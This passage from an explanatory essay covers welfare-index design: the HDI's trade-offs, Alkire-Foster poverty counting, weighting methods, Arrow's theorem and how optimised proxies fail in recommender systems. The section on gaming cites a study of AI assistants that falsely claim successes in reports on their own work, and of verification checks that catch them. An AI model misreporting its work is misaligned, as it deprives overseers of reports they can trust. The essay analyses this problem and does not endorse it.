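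| HDI by geometric mean | | 0.600 | 0.545 |

Until 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which adds the three scores and divides by three. It now uses the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root. The change leaves the balanced country's index the same but lowers the unbalanced country's to below 0.550, UNDP's cutoff for low human development.

UNDP made the change because an arithmetic mean treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes. If the unbalanced country's health score fell from 0.9 to 0.8, its education score would have to rise by 0.1 to keep the arithmetic mean the same, but by less than 0.04 to keep the geometric mean the same. The geometric mean gives more weight to each gain in education because education has the lower score.

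UNDP also gives no credit for income above $75,000 per person, a level that nine countries exceeded in 2023. The cap does little harm when the index is used to compare countries, but software that maximised such an index would give up any amount of income above the cap for a slight gain in health, just as it would sacrifice a dimension that the index left out.

### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life. Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's Development Research Group, calculated this price for the HDI as the extra income needed to make up for losing one year of life expectancy.

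With an arithmetic mean and today's scales, a year of life is worth about 10% of average income in every country. With a geometric mean, what matters is the proportional change in each score. For a country with income *Y* and life expectancy *L*,

value of a year = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

Ravallion would have preferred an index developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. One version averages the square roots of the three scores, which also favours balance but less strongly. The table applies all three formulas to Benin, using UNDP's 2023 figures, and to two invented countries.

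| | Income | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Square roots | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor country | $500 | 55 | $51 | $34 | $23 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $363 | $339 |
| Rich country | $60,000 | 82 | $6,111 | $6,151 | $6,191 |

Benin could therefore raise its HDI by 0.001 with about three more months of life expectancy or about $80 more income per person.

The 2010 scales produced much more extreme results for the poorest countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the HDI's implicit value for an extra year of life was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $5.51 in Liberia, but about $9,000 in the richest countries. The richest country's figure was more than 17,000 times the poorest's, although its average income was only 460 times higher. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and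 shortened lives by a year would have increased its HDI. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

The minimum income explains much of Zimbabwe's figure. According to a guide to the 2010 index from The English School in Cyprus, the minimum was then $163, and Zimbabwe's income was only slightly higher. Its income score was therefore close to zero, so a few cents raised it by a large proportion. Only the minimums, not the maximums, appear in the formula for the geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) set the minimum life expectancy at 25 years. Using 25 today instead of 20 would raise the value of a year of life in Benin by 14%, even with the same weights.

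According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Francisco Rodríguez defended the new HDI by arguing that it was incorrect to calculate such monetary values and that the new formula was right to make the dimensions imperfect substitutes. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw, but replied that nobody can care about substitution and ignore trade-off rates, since they are the same thing. He was also concerned that the index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return, a finding he reported in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012).

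A later reply, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, accepts that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-off rates than the HDI but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Its author traces each problem to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without those assumptions. Designers therefore need to check both the rankings and the trade-off rates, because a formula can look reasonable when judged by only one of them.

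A recommender trained to maximize a welfare index would make every trade between dimensions it could find that raised the index, including trades no government would make, such as shortening its citizens' lives for 52 cents a head to raise its HDI. A company can run Ravallion's test before launch by calculating, at several starting points, how much of each dimension could be lost in exchange for one more unit of another without lowering the index.

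### Counting deprivations

The HDI averages each dimension over a whole population before combining them, which hides how each one is distributed among people. UNDP also publishes a version that discounts each dimension's score for inequality. This lowers Nepal's 2023 value from 0.622 to 0.437. But UNDP acknowledges that this version can't capture overlapping disadvantages, because that would require all the data on each person to come from one survey.

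The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster start with individuals instead. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set out a method that works as follows:

1. Set a cut-off for each dimension. A person below it is deprived in that dimension.
2. Give each dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add the weights of each person's deprivations to get a deprivation score.
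4. Set a second cut-off for this score. Anyone who reaches it counts as poor.
5. Multiply the headcount, which is the share of people who are poor, by the intensity, which is the average deprivation score among the poor.

The second cut-off avoids two extremes. If one deprivation were enough, almost everyone would count as poor when the list of dimensions is long. If people had to be deprived in every dimension, someone who lacked everything except good health would not count as poor.

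UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) applies the method to 108 countries. Its two health and two education indicators are weighted 1/6 each, and its six indicators of living standards 1/18 each. People count as poor if their score is at least 1/3. A household with an undernourished child, no electricity and a wood stove scores 5/18, just below the cutoff. If it also shares a toilet with the neighbours, it scores 6/18, which equals the cutoff, and everyone in it counts as poor. The index counts 1.2 billion people as poor, or 18.9% of the population of those countries.

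Multiplying the headcount by intensity makes the index change when someone remains poor but becomes deprived in more or fewer dimensions. The headcount alone would stay the same. In a memo to Coneval, the Mexican agency responsible for measuring poverty, Alkire and Foster (2009) gave this as a reason for using the product.

A platform could use the same method to find users it serves badly. Suppose it scores five users from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, sets each cut-off at 5, weights the dimensions equally and counts anyone with at least two deprivations as badly served.

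| User | Being informed | Keeping up friendships | Controlling their time | Deprivations | Badly served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Quinn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Rosa | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | No |
| Sam | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Tom | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | No |

The headcount is 2/5, and the intensity is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 5/6. The index is their product, 0.333, and the company wants to lower it. Alkire and Foster also describe versions that measure how far each person falls below the cut-off. For Quinn's score of 1, the gap is 4/5 of the cut-off. The last column averages the gaps of badly served users over all fifteen scores, counting the gap for all other scores as zero.

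| Change | Total points gained | Index based on counts | Index based on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 | 0.173 |
| Priya's information score rises from 4.5 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Quinn's information score rises from 1 to 5 | 4 | 0.267 | 0.120 |
| All Quinn's scores rise from 1 to 4 | 9 | 0.333 | 0.053 |

Half a point for Priya lowers the count-based index twice as much as four points for Quinn, who needs help far more. Nine points for Quinn don't lower it at all if none of the scores crosses a cut-off. Software that minimised this index would concentrate on people like Priya. It could also let Quinn's scores fall to 0 and Tom's to 5 without raising the index, which changes only when a score crosses a cut-off.

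Governments face the same incentive. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals call on countries to at least halve the proportion of people in poverty by 2030, and the fastest way to make progress is to help people just below the poverty line. UNDP finds that 33 countries have halved their poverty index in fewer than 15 years, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much of that progress reached the poorest.

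The gap-based index removes most of this distortion, because helping Quinn lowers it much more than helping Priya does. But it needs measures in which the distances between answers are meaningful, whereas Alkire and Foster designed the count-based version to work with measures that only put people in order, such as a survey answer of "often", "sometimes" or "never". Neither version would stop the software from lowering Tom's scores to 5.

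### Formulas that limit the damage from bad weights

The choice of formula can also make up for mistakes in the weights. In the four-attribute example, true value is the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. Maximising a weighted sum with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 gave a true value of only 12.8. The table shows the results of using the same bad weights in two other formulas, along with a rule that needs no weights. A weighted geometric mean raises each attribute to a power equal to its share of the total weight, then multiplies the results. A weighted harmonic mean takes the weighted average of the attributes' reciprocals, then takes the reciprocal of that average, which penalises low levels even more.

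| What the system maximises | Favoured attribute | Each of the others | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 9.9 | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 8.8 | 2.8 | 17.1 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 7.8 | 3.6 | 18.6 |
| Lowest attribute | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each further unit of an attribute uses attention in proportion to the level already reached. A system that maximises a weighted sum therefore sets the levels in proportion to the weights, at 10 to 1. In a geometric mean, each further unit also adds less to the index as the level rises, so the levels are proportional to the square roots of the weights, at about 3.2 to 1. The same mistake in the weights therefore does much less harm.

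This comparison favours balanced formulas, because the best feed in the example is perfectly balanced. If the weights are right instead, and the first attribute is worth ten times as much as each of the others, the weighted sum reaches the best possible value, 101.5. The geometric mean reaches 96.0, and maximising the lowest attribute reaches only 65. Compared with the weighted sum, the geometric mean therefore loses about 5% of the value if the weights are right and gains a third if they are as wrong as in the example, so it looks like the better choice for a company that doubts its weights.

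Maximising the lowest attribute gives a still better result, 20, but only because all four attributes are on comparable scales. Suppose a faulty scale records revenue at a tenth of its true level. To make the four scores equal, the system would raise revenue to ten times the level of the others, and true value would be 12.8, the same as with the badly weighted sum. A company that uses this rule is therefore still choosing weights when it chooses its scales. With survey scores, it is hard to say whether a 5 for friendship is as good as a 5 for being informed.

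An equally weighted geometric mean would still yield a true value of 20 with the faulty scale. Recording one attribute at a tenth of its level divides the index by the same number for every feed, so the ranking doesn't change. Where the scale starts does matter, as Zimbabwe's income showed. If the company counted only revenue above a level of 5, the system would favour revenue and true value would fall to 19.2.

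Balanced formulas can also fail when one dimension is very low or can't be improved. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. If a user has no friends on the platform and scores 0 for friendship, the index stays at 0 however well informed they become, so the system has no incentive to improve the rest of their feed. If community wellbeing can't rise above 2 whatever the company does, a system that maximises the lowest attribute gains nothing by raising the others above 2 and may leave the total at 8. Maximising a geometric mean would raise the other three to 5.7 each, for a total of 19.0. A rule that compares the next-lowest attribute when two feeds tie on the lowest would give the same result.

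### When people want different things

All these formulas can apply the same weights to everybody, but people disagree about what matters. An index that respects these differences faces a conflict between two principles that both sound obvious. The first is that a person who has more of everything than someone else is better off than them. Sen, in his Tanner Lectures, calls the simplest ranking of this kind the "dominance partial ordering". The second is that a person who prefers one situation to another is better off in the one they prefer.

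Suppose the first number in each pair scores how well a feed informs someone and the second scores how much control it leaves them over their time. Ann cares mainly about information and prefers (4, 1) to (1.1, 4.1). Bob cares mainly about his time and prefers (1, 4) to (4.1, 1.1). The two principles imply that:

- Ann with (4, 1) is better off than Ann with (1.1, 4.1), because she prefers it;
- Ann with (1.1, 4.1) is better off than Bob with (1, 4), because she has more of both;
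- Bob with (1, 4) is better off than Bob with (4.1, 1.1), because he prefers it;
- Bob with (4.1, 1.1) is better off than Ann with (4, 1), because he has more of both.

The list starts and ends with Ann at (4, 1), which implies that she is better off than herself. An index gives each situation a number, and no number can be greater than itself, so no index can satisfy both principles here.

The same circle arises from any two feeds that Ann and Bob rank in opposite ways, here (4, 1) and (1, 4), if we slightly improve the one each of them likes less on both measures. The only exception is when their preferences are so finely balanced that any improvement would reverse them. Sen's intersection method can't resolve the conflict unless everyone's preferences are identical, as Brun and Tungodden (1998) conclude in *The indexing impasse*. This is because the method always ranks someone with more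 of everything as better off, and the circle uses no other comparison between people.

Pattanaik and Xu (2008) show in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* that the same problem arises whenever the weights depend on context. They borrow an example from Caspar Hare, in which a buyer cares more about comfort when comparing two Mercedes and more about style when comparing two Bentleys. A company that gave information more weight on its news app than on its video app would get a similarly circular ranking if it tried to rank users of both apps on one index.

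There are several solutions, each with a drawback. In the table, Ann values information three times as much as control of her time, and Bob values control of his time three times as much as information. The table compares an index that weights both measures equally with a personal index that depends on each person's preferences. A person's score on the personal index is the single score a feed would need on both measures for them to like it exactly as much as their own.

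| Situation | Sum with equal weights | Personal index |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with (4, 1) | 5.0 | 3.25 |
| Ann with (1.1, 4.1) | 5.2 | 1.85 |
| Bob with (1, 4) | 5.0 | 3.25 |
| Bob with (4.1, 1.1) | 5.2 | 1.85 |

The equal-weights index keeps the principle that more of everything is better but overrides both people's preferences. If a recommender maximised it and had only these feeds to choose from, it would give Ann (1.1, 4.1) and Bob (4.1, 1.1). The total would rise by 0.4, but both would be worse off by their own standards. This would be proxy failure even though the index covered every dimension and the measurements were accurate.

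The personal index respects both people's preferences, but as a result it ranks Ann, who has (1.1, 4.1), below Bob, who has less of both at (1, 4). In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends such rankings by arguing that someone can have more of everything and still be far from the mix they want, while someone with less has almost exactly the right mix. His approach keeps the principle that more is better, but only along a single line of reference situations, which here are the feeds with equal scores. It depends on the choice of reference, as does equivalent income, which belongs to the same family.

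Another option is to compare people by their reported satisfaction. If Ann rates her life at 7 and Bob rates his at 6, Ann counts as better off, whatever each of them has. This avoids the circularity, but it gives up the principle that a person with more of everything is better off, and it brings back the problems of adaptation and generous ratings.

Fleurbaey proves that the conflict also arises when we compare people's opportunities instead of their outcomes, so a capability theorist can't escape it that way. Comparing opportunities sounds more reasonable because Ann would count as better off than Bob if she could match and exceed anything he could achieve, whatever either of them chooses. Fleurbaey concedes that a badly composed set of opportunities does less harm than a badly composed outcome, because it leaves some choice, but he thinks people should have a say in which opportunities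 they get.

A recommender can avoid much of the conflict by not comparing users. It can choose between two feeds for Ann using only her trade-off rates, without ranking her welfare against Bob's. The company does have to compare users when it tests a change that helps some and harms others, or decides whose problems to fix first. It must then either apply common weights, which some users will reject, or use a personal index, which can rank one user as worse off than another who has less of everything.

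## Who sets the weights and how they are revised

A company that applies common weights must choose them, and its choice can determine the result. *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) describes a 1987 study that ranked 329 American metropolitan areas on measures such as climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could rank first on the same data, 150 could rank last, and 59 could rank either first or last.

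Decancq and Lugo sort eight ways of setting weights into three classes:

| Class | Source of the weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Patterns in the measurements | How rare each deprivation is; statistical correlations; the weights most flattering to each person |
| Normative | Someone's judgement of what matters | Equal or arbitrary weights; expert opinion; prices |
| Hybrid | People's own valuations combined with data | Stated preferences; the statistical link between each dimension and life satisfaction |

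### Why data alone can't supply weights

Data-driven weights appeal to designers who want to keep their own opinions out of an index. Following David Hume, Decancq and Lugo object that facts about how people live don't establish what ought to matter to them.

Principal component analysis, the most common statistical method for setting weights, finds the weighted sum of the measures that varies most from person to person. A measure therefore gets a large weight if it rises and falls with the others. Suppose users who are well informed also tend to keep up their friendships, with a correlation of 0.8. Both measures have a correlation of −0.3 with control over one's time, perhaps because heavy users do well on the first two and badly on the third. If information and friendship each get a weight of 1, control over time gets −0.6. A platform that maximised this index would raise its score by reducing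 its users' control over their time.

Supporters of weights based on variance want to avoid counting the same thing twice when two measures move together. But a welfare index has several dimensions because some important things don't move together. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also warns that these weights may not match what matters for people's wellbeing.

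Another data-driven method gives a deprivation more weight when it is rare, on the theory that people feel a lack more when most others don't share it. In one version, the weight is the share of people who do not have the problem. If a platform multiplies this weight by the share of users who suffer abuse, abuse that reaches 10% of users adds 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) to the index of harm, and so does abuse that reaches 90%. Once half the users suffer abuse, software that minimised the index could improve its score by spreading abuse to the rest. Fixing the weights at their starting values would remove that incentive, but the weights still wouldn't measure how bad abuse is.

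A third method gives each person the weights that make their score highest. This avoids imposing one view of the good life on everyone, but the things people have most of aren't necessarily the things they value most. On a platform, the score of a well-informed user who had lost control of their time would mainly reflect how well informed they were.

### Asking experts and the public

Normative weights avoid Hume's objection, but they put some people's values ahead of others'. Many indices weight all dimensions equally, which Chowdhury and Squire (quoted by Decancq and Lugo) call "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Yet when Chowdhury and Squire surveyed development researchers around the world about the Human Development Index, their average answer did not differ significantly from equal weights. Even if experts agree with each other, they may be poor judges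 of what other people care about.

Hybrid methods derive weights by asking the people the index describes what they value, or by inferring it from their reported life satisfaction. Inference is difficult when dimensions move together, because statistical methods can't separate their effects. The problem of adaptation also affects inference.

The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, lets visitors to its website set the weights. They rate eleven topics, such as housing, health and work-life balance, from 0 to 5, and the site ranks countries accordingly. Each topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings, so a visitor who gives health a 5 and everything else a 1 puts a third of the weight on health. Health, life satisfaction and education have been the favourites among visitors who shared their ratings. But those visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative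 sample of any country's population.

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot (2014) asked people to make trade-offs between aspects of wellbeing instead of rating them one by one. They compiled 136 aspects from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists. About 4,600 American respondents then chose between pairs of options, each offering more of some aspects and less of others. If someone prefers slightly better health to slightly more free time, for example, the gain in health is probably worth more to them. The researchers used these choices to estimate the relative value of a small increase in each aspect.

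Respondents valued happiness, life satisfaction and health among the most, along with their family's wellbeing, security, living by their values and freedom of choice. This counts against using life satisfaction as the only measure and supports Sen's view that freedom matters in its own right. When choosing between national policies instead of personal options, respondents also highly valued political rights and compassion towards people who struggle. A platform would therefore have to decide whether to ask people what they want for themselves or for everyone. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might choose differently if they had to live with the results.

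Some countries have involved the public in measuring poverty. El Salvador consulted people in poor communities before launching its national index in 2015. The index has twenty indicators, including crime, restrictions on daily life because of insecurity, and a lack of public space for recreation, none of which is in the UNDP's global index. The consultation influenced which indicators were included but not their weights, which are all equal. In the Maldives, researchers asked a random sample of people to rank the dimensions of their standard of living, converted each person's ranking into weights, and averaged the weights across the sample.

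Basing weights on public opinion doesn't always change the result much. Decancq and Lugo report that European poverty indices ranked countries in a similar order whether or not their weights came from a survey about which items people consider necessary. Exact weights matter less when dimensions are strongly correlated, because a country that does well on one tends to do well on the others. These correlations are less dependable in a recommender, because software that maximises an index will search for feeds in which they fail.

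### Designing recommenders with the people affected

Ordinary users have little say in what a recommender maximises. Designers typically think of a change, test it on past data and then try it on users, who contribute mainly by clicking or not clicking. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users, creators and others affected should help choose the objective and the measures of success. In the fullest version of this proposal, these groups would have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the results justify a launch.

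Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish this from consultation, in which designers ask for opinions but make the decision themselves. They admit nobody yet knows how to do it well. Even experienced designers find the metrics hard to interpret, and participants can't see some effects. For example, a user can judge whether their own feed is interesting, but can't tell from it whether creators of equal merit get equal exposure. Ekstrand and colleagues recommend starting with small systems and applying the lessons to global ones.

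WeBuildAI, an early case, was about that size. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh that decides which organisation receives each donation. Its donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations built models of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The software gives more points for higher ranks and adds up each recipient's points across the models, a method known as a Borda count.

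Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs. The process also improved the distribution of donations and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. These results are good evidence that people without technical training can help set an algorithm's trade-offs. But the group also had to decide how much each kind of participant's vote should count, which is itself a weighting problem. A charity's donors and volunteers also have less reason to manipulate the outcome than people who earn their living from a feed.

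### Controls for individual users

Large platforms have mostly given users controls over their own feeds instead of a say in the common objective. In 2022, Meta introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons (*New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*) and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that since October 2026 Facebook has also let users describe what they want in their own words. Facebook may ask a follow-up question after someone presses one of the buttons.

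Meta's other apps have similar tools. Instagram uses language models to describe clusters of posts in ordinary words, so users can see which topics the system thinks they like, then add or remove some. Threads lets people ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. A user can, for example, ask for more baseball and less stressful news. As described, these tools cover topics and, in future, moods and kinds of content, but not the weights on replies or viewing time, so the company still decides what counts as success.

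Most people seem to use such controls rarely. Cunningham and colleagues found that usage was often low across platforms, although the controls people did use agreed well with survey answers and measures of quality. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses a Mozilla dataset on unwanted YouTube videos. About 60% of the 7,601 users reported fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw, and 96% fewer than one in a hundred. These users were volunteers who had installed a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so ordinary users may well report even fewer.

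Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content. According to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), many YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed, and some people avoided controls because they thought the effects were irreversible. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes users who feel that something is wrong with their feed but can't say what they want instead. Facebook's follow-up questions might help them. Participants in the trial in *Beyond Centralization* (2026) changed their settings 248 times, so people may use controls more when the controls are easy to see. But the participants may also have used them more because they knew they were being studied.

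Users can be satisfied with controls that don't work. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that had controls, even though the controls had random effects. A company that judged its controls by satisfaction alone could therefore consider them a success even if they didn't work.

### Does participation resist gaming?

Letting the public vote on the weights offers some protection against a company's own teams, who can no longer adjust the weights until a favoured launch looks like a success. It does less to stop software or producers from exploiting the chosen weights, and it gives everyone with a stake in the result a reason to influence the vote.

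If a platform learned common weights from its user controls, the few people who use the controls most would have the most influence, and they may not be representative of all users. Organised groups could also use the controls in bulk to shift the weights. Cunningham and colleagues note that controls suffer from selection bias and are open to gaming, whereas surveys usually go to a random sample. A producer who buys a thousand fake accounts can't easily get them into a small random sample of verified users.

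Participants can also exaggerate. Suppose 100 people decide how much weight an index should give to information, and the company averages their answers. Sixty people want 50% and forty want 70%, so honest answers average 58%. If the forty all answer 100%, the average rises to 70%, which is what they wanted. The median is 50% in both cases, because the forty are above it whether or not they exaggerate. Designers of a European index of active citizenship used the median of 27 experts' answers. But with several dimensions the medians may not add up to 100%, and rescaling them lets exaggeration have some effect again. The median also doesn't protect an open poll from fake accounts. In this example, 21 extra votes for 100% would raise the median from 50% to 70%.

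Answers may also depend on how the company asks. A note by ODI, a British think tank, cites a study of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis in which researchers used several questionnaires to value states of health. The estimated cost of gaining one year of healthy life differed by more than 100% between the lowest and highest results. A larger sample reduces random variation, but it can't correct a question that biases everyone's answers in the same direction, so whoever writes the question partly sets the weights. The feed can influence answers too. Users who see mostly friends' posts may come to care more about friends and less about news, and their answers to the next survey would then support what the system already does.

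Even honest, stable answers may be impossible to merge in a fully satisfactory way. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can guarantee all of the following:

- it gives a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too;
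- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

A Borda count fails the third condition, and a company could exploit this. Suppose five people vote on weightings A and B. Three prefer A, so A wins. The company prefers B and adds a third weighting, C, that everyone likes less than B. The three supporters of A rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

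Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out every reasonable way of voting. If people are choosing one number, and each likes a value less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking with the median favourite at the top. A company could also use each person's own weights where possible, but it would need common weights for harassment and false rumours, because one user's settings can't protect other users from them.

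### Changing the objective as conditions change

A one-off vote also goes out of date, because a dimension that was worth a lot when it was scarce may be worth less after it improves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under strong assumptions, a designer who keeps changing a short objective can reach the best possible state. Their rule uses the "sensitivity" of each attribute, which is how much true value a small increase adds for the resources it uses:

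sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here *U* is true value, *C* is the use of resources and *sᵢ* is the current level of the attribute. In the four-attribute recommender example, each unit of an attribute adds 1 to true value and uses attention in proportion to the level already reached, so the sensitivity is 1/(2*sᵢ*), which is highest for the scarcest attribute.

Proposition 5 tells the designer to put the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective, hold the others constant, and choose again after each round. Starting from the same feed as before, the results are:

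| Round | Attributes in the objective | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Quality, diversity | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6 | 19.80 |
| 2 | Revenue, wellbeing | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 19.996 |
| 3 | Revenue, quality | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 19.998 |
| 4 | Diversity, wellbeing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The system reaches the best possible value of 20, even though no round uses more than two attributes. A fixed objective of revenue and engagement quality ends at 14.1. In the proof, each round can only raise true value because the objective values its attributes correctly and nothing else changes. The process stops only when all sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over. At that point no possible state is better, provided that further units of each attribute do not bring increasing returns.

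Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a version that lets the other attributes change. The objective contains the most sensitive attributes, and the system may reduce others only to free resources for these. Improvement is then certain only close to the current state, so people must be able to change the objective before the system moves far from it. In the earlier example, the path that ended at 14.1 passed through the best state, and this rule would have stopped it there.

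Repeatedly asking the public to re-weight the index resembles these procedures, but a survey provides only part of the information they need. People can compare a little less abuse with a little more news, but the company has to work out how much attention each change would use. In the example, every unit is worth the same to people at every level, so an accurate survey would produce equal weights each time, and all the differences in sensitivity come from the use of attention.

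The survey must also ask about small changes from today's feed. Someone who rarely sees abuse may consider safety from it the most important thing on a platform and still prefer an improvement in the news. The choices in the study by Benjamin and colleagues come closer to measuring preferences between small changes than the general ratings on the OECD's website. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single person's preferences and leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

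Neth objects that choosing a new proxy requires the measurements whose absence led people to use proxies in the first place. Any attribute might eventually need to be added to the objective, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true value. Without these measurements, it is also hard to hold the remaining attributes constant.

Public participation answers part of this objection. Choosing which attributes to include requires only a ranking of sensitivities, and people's comparisons could help produce a rough one without an exact measure of true value. Participants may also report a loss that no metric records, as people in El Salvador could with insecurity. But they can't report a loss they haven't noticed, such as a slow decline in a community's knowledge of its own politics. They also need time to respond. A company that changes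 its ranking system every two weeks and consults the public once a year could make 26 changes before the public can correct the weights.

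## Are several measures harder to game than one?

Public control of the weights does little to stop people from faking the scores that the weights apply to. Supporters of a multidimensional objective can reply that several measures are harder to fake than one, and under the right conditions the advantage is large. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calculates it for AI assistants that report on their own work and may claim successes they haven't achieved. Suppose *K* independent checks each catch a false claim with probability *s*, and one failed check is enough to reject the claim. A false claim escapes only if every check misses it, so

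share of false claims that escape = (1 − s)ᴷ

If each check catches half the false claims, one check lets 50% through, five let about 3% through and ten about 0.1%.

Several mediocre checks can therefore catch as many fakes as one very good one. By the formula, it takes about 2.3 checks that each catch 50% of fakes to match one that catches 80%. A company should buy the better check if it costs less than 2.3 times as much as a weaker one, so the choice between one well-tested measure and several rougher ones depends partly on price.

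Most of the benefit depends on the checks failing independently. If all five miss the same half of the fakes, half still get through. In a milder case, a fifth of the fakes use a trick that no check can detect, and each check independently catches half of the rest. Five checks then let 22.5% of all fakes through, and a thousand would still let 20% through. Networks of fake accounts create this kind of shared weakness in likes, replies and shares, because they can produce all three.

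Su also assumes that the penalty for getting caught is at least as large as the gain from a successful fake. Without a penalty, a producer can keep trying. Someone who submits 100 fake posts, each with about a 3% chance of escaping detection, has about a 96% chance of getting at least one through. Fakes can also make up much more than 3% of the posts that pass. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are fake and all 100 genuine ones pass, about 28 fakes also pass, making up 22% of the accepted posts.

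In Su's simulation, a package of incentives reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 11.5%. The package included verification, but it also changed how much computing power each task received and tied future resources to past performance, so verification may not explain the whole reduction.

### Checks and sums

Unlike a set of checks, an index usually adds up scores, so it rewards faking even some of the measures. Suppose an honest article scores 6 out of 10 on each of five measures, and a content farm's post deserves a 2 on each. If the farm fakes three of its scores up to 10, its post totals 34 and beats the article's 30.

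| | Sum | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest article | 30 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Farm's post, three measures faked | 34 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Farm's post, four measures faked | 42 | 7.2 | 2 |

To win, the farm must fake three of the five measures if the index is a sum, four if it is a geometric mean, and all five if it is the lowest score. The formulas that limit the damage from bad weights therefore also make the index harder to inflate.

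Judging an article by its lowest score makes sabotage easier, because a hostile group can bury a good article by attacking one measure, for example by filing a wave of false reports. Under a sum, an article with a total of 30 still has 24 after an attack pushes one of its scores from 6 to 0. A platform that expects both sabotage and attempts to inflate scores needs to protect each measure separately, whatever formula it uses.

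### Averages and extreme errors

Averaging several measures of the same thing can also reduce ordinary noise. If their errors are independent and of similar size, the average of four measures has half the typical error of one. Faked scores, however, tend to produce rare but enormous errors. Statisticians call such a distribution of errors heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

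*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error, and proves that the harm from optimising the measure depends heavily on the tail of the error's distribution. In the paper, optimising means keeping only the items with the highest scores. If both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the measure loses its usefulness very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has a maximum and the error has a heavy tail, stricter selection at first raises the average true value of the chosen items, then lowers it until they are no better than a random choice. The paper calls it the weak Goodhart's law when further optimisation is useless and the strong version when it does harm.

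They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive. By the same formula, a feed that shows 10 of 500 candidate posts would need a correlation of about 0.9998.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average of several measures has a tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed of them. Suppose a platform averages five measures of the quality of 10,000 posts. True quality and ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but bots have inflated one of the five measures by 100 points for ten of the posts. Averaging reduces this to 20 points, but the other posts hardly ever average above 5, so the ten inflated posts take the top ten places.

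El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest using robust statistics instead. The median, one of the simplest robust methods, would work well here, since inflating one measure of five raises the median by only about 0.3 points on average. But the median makes sense only if the five measures estimate the same quantity. A median across five dimensions of welfare would ignore how bad the worst two were. A company would do better to take several measures of each dimension, use their median as its score, and combine the scores with a formula that favours balance. For six capabilities with three measures each, it would need eighteen measures in total.

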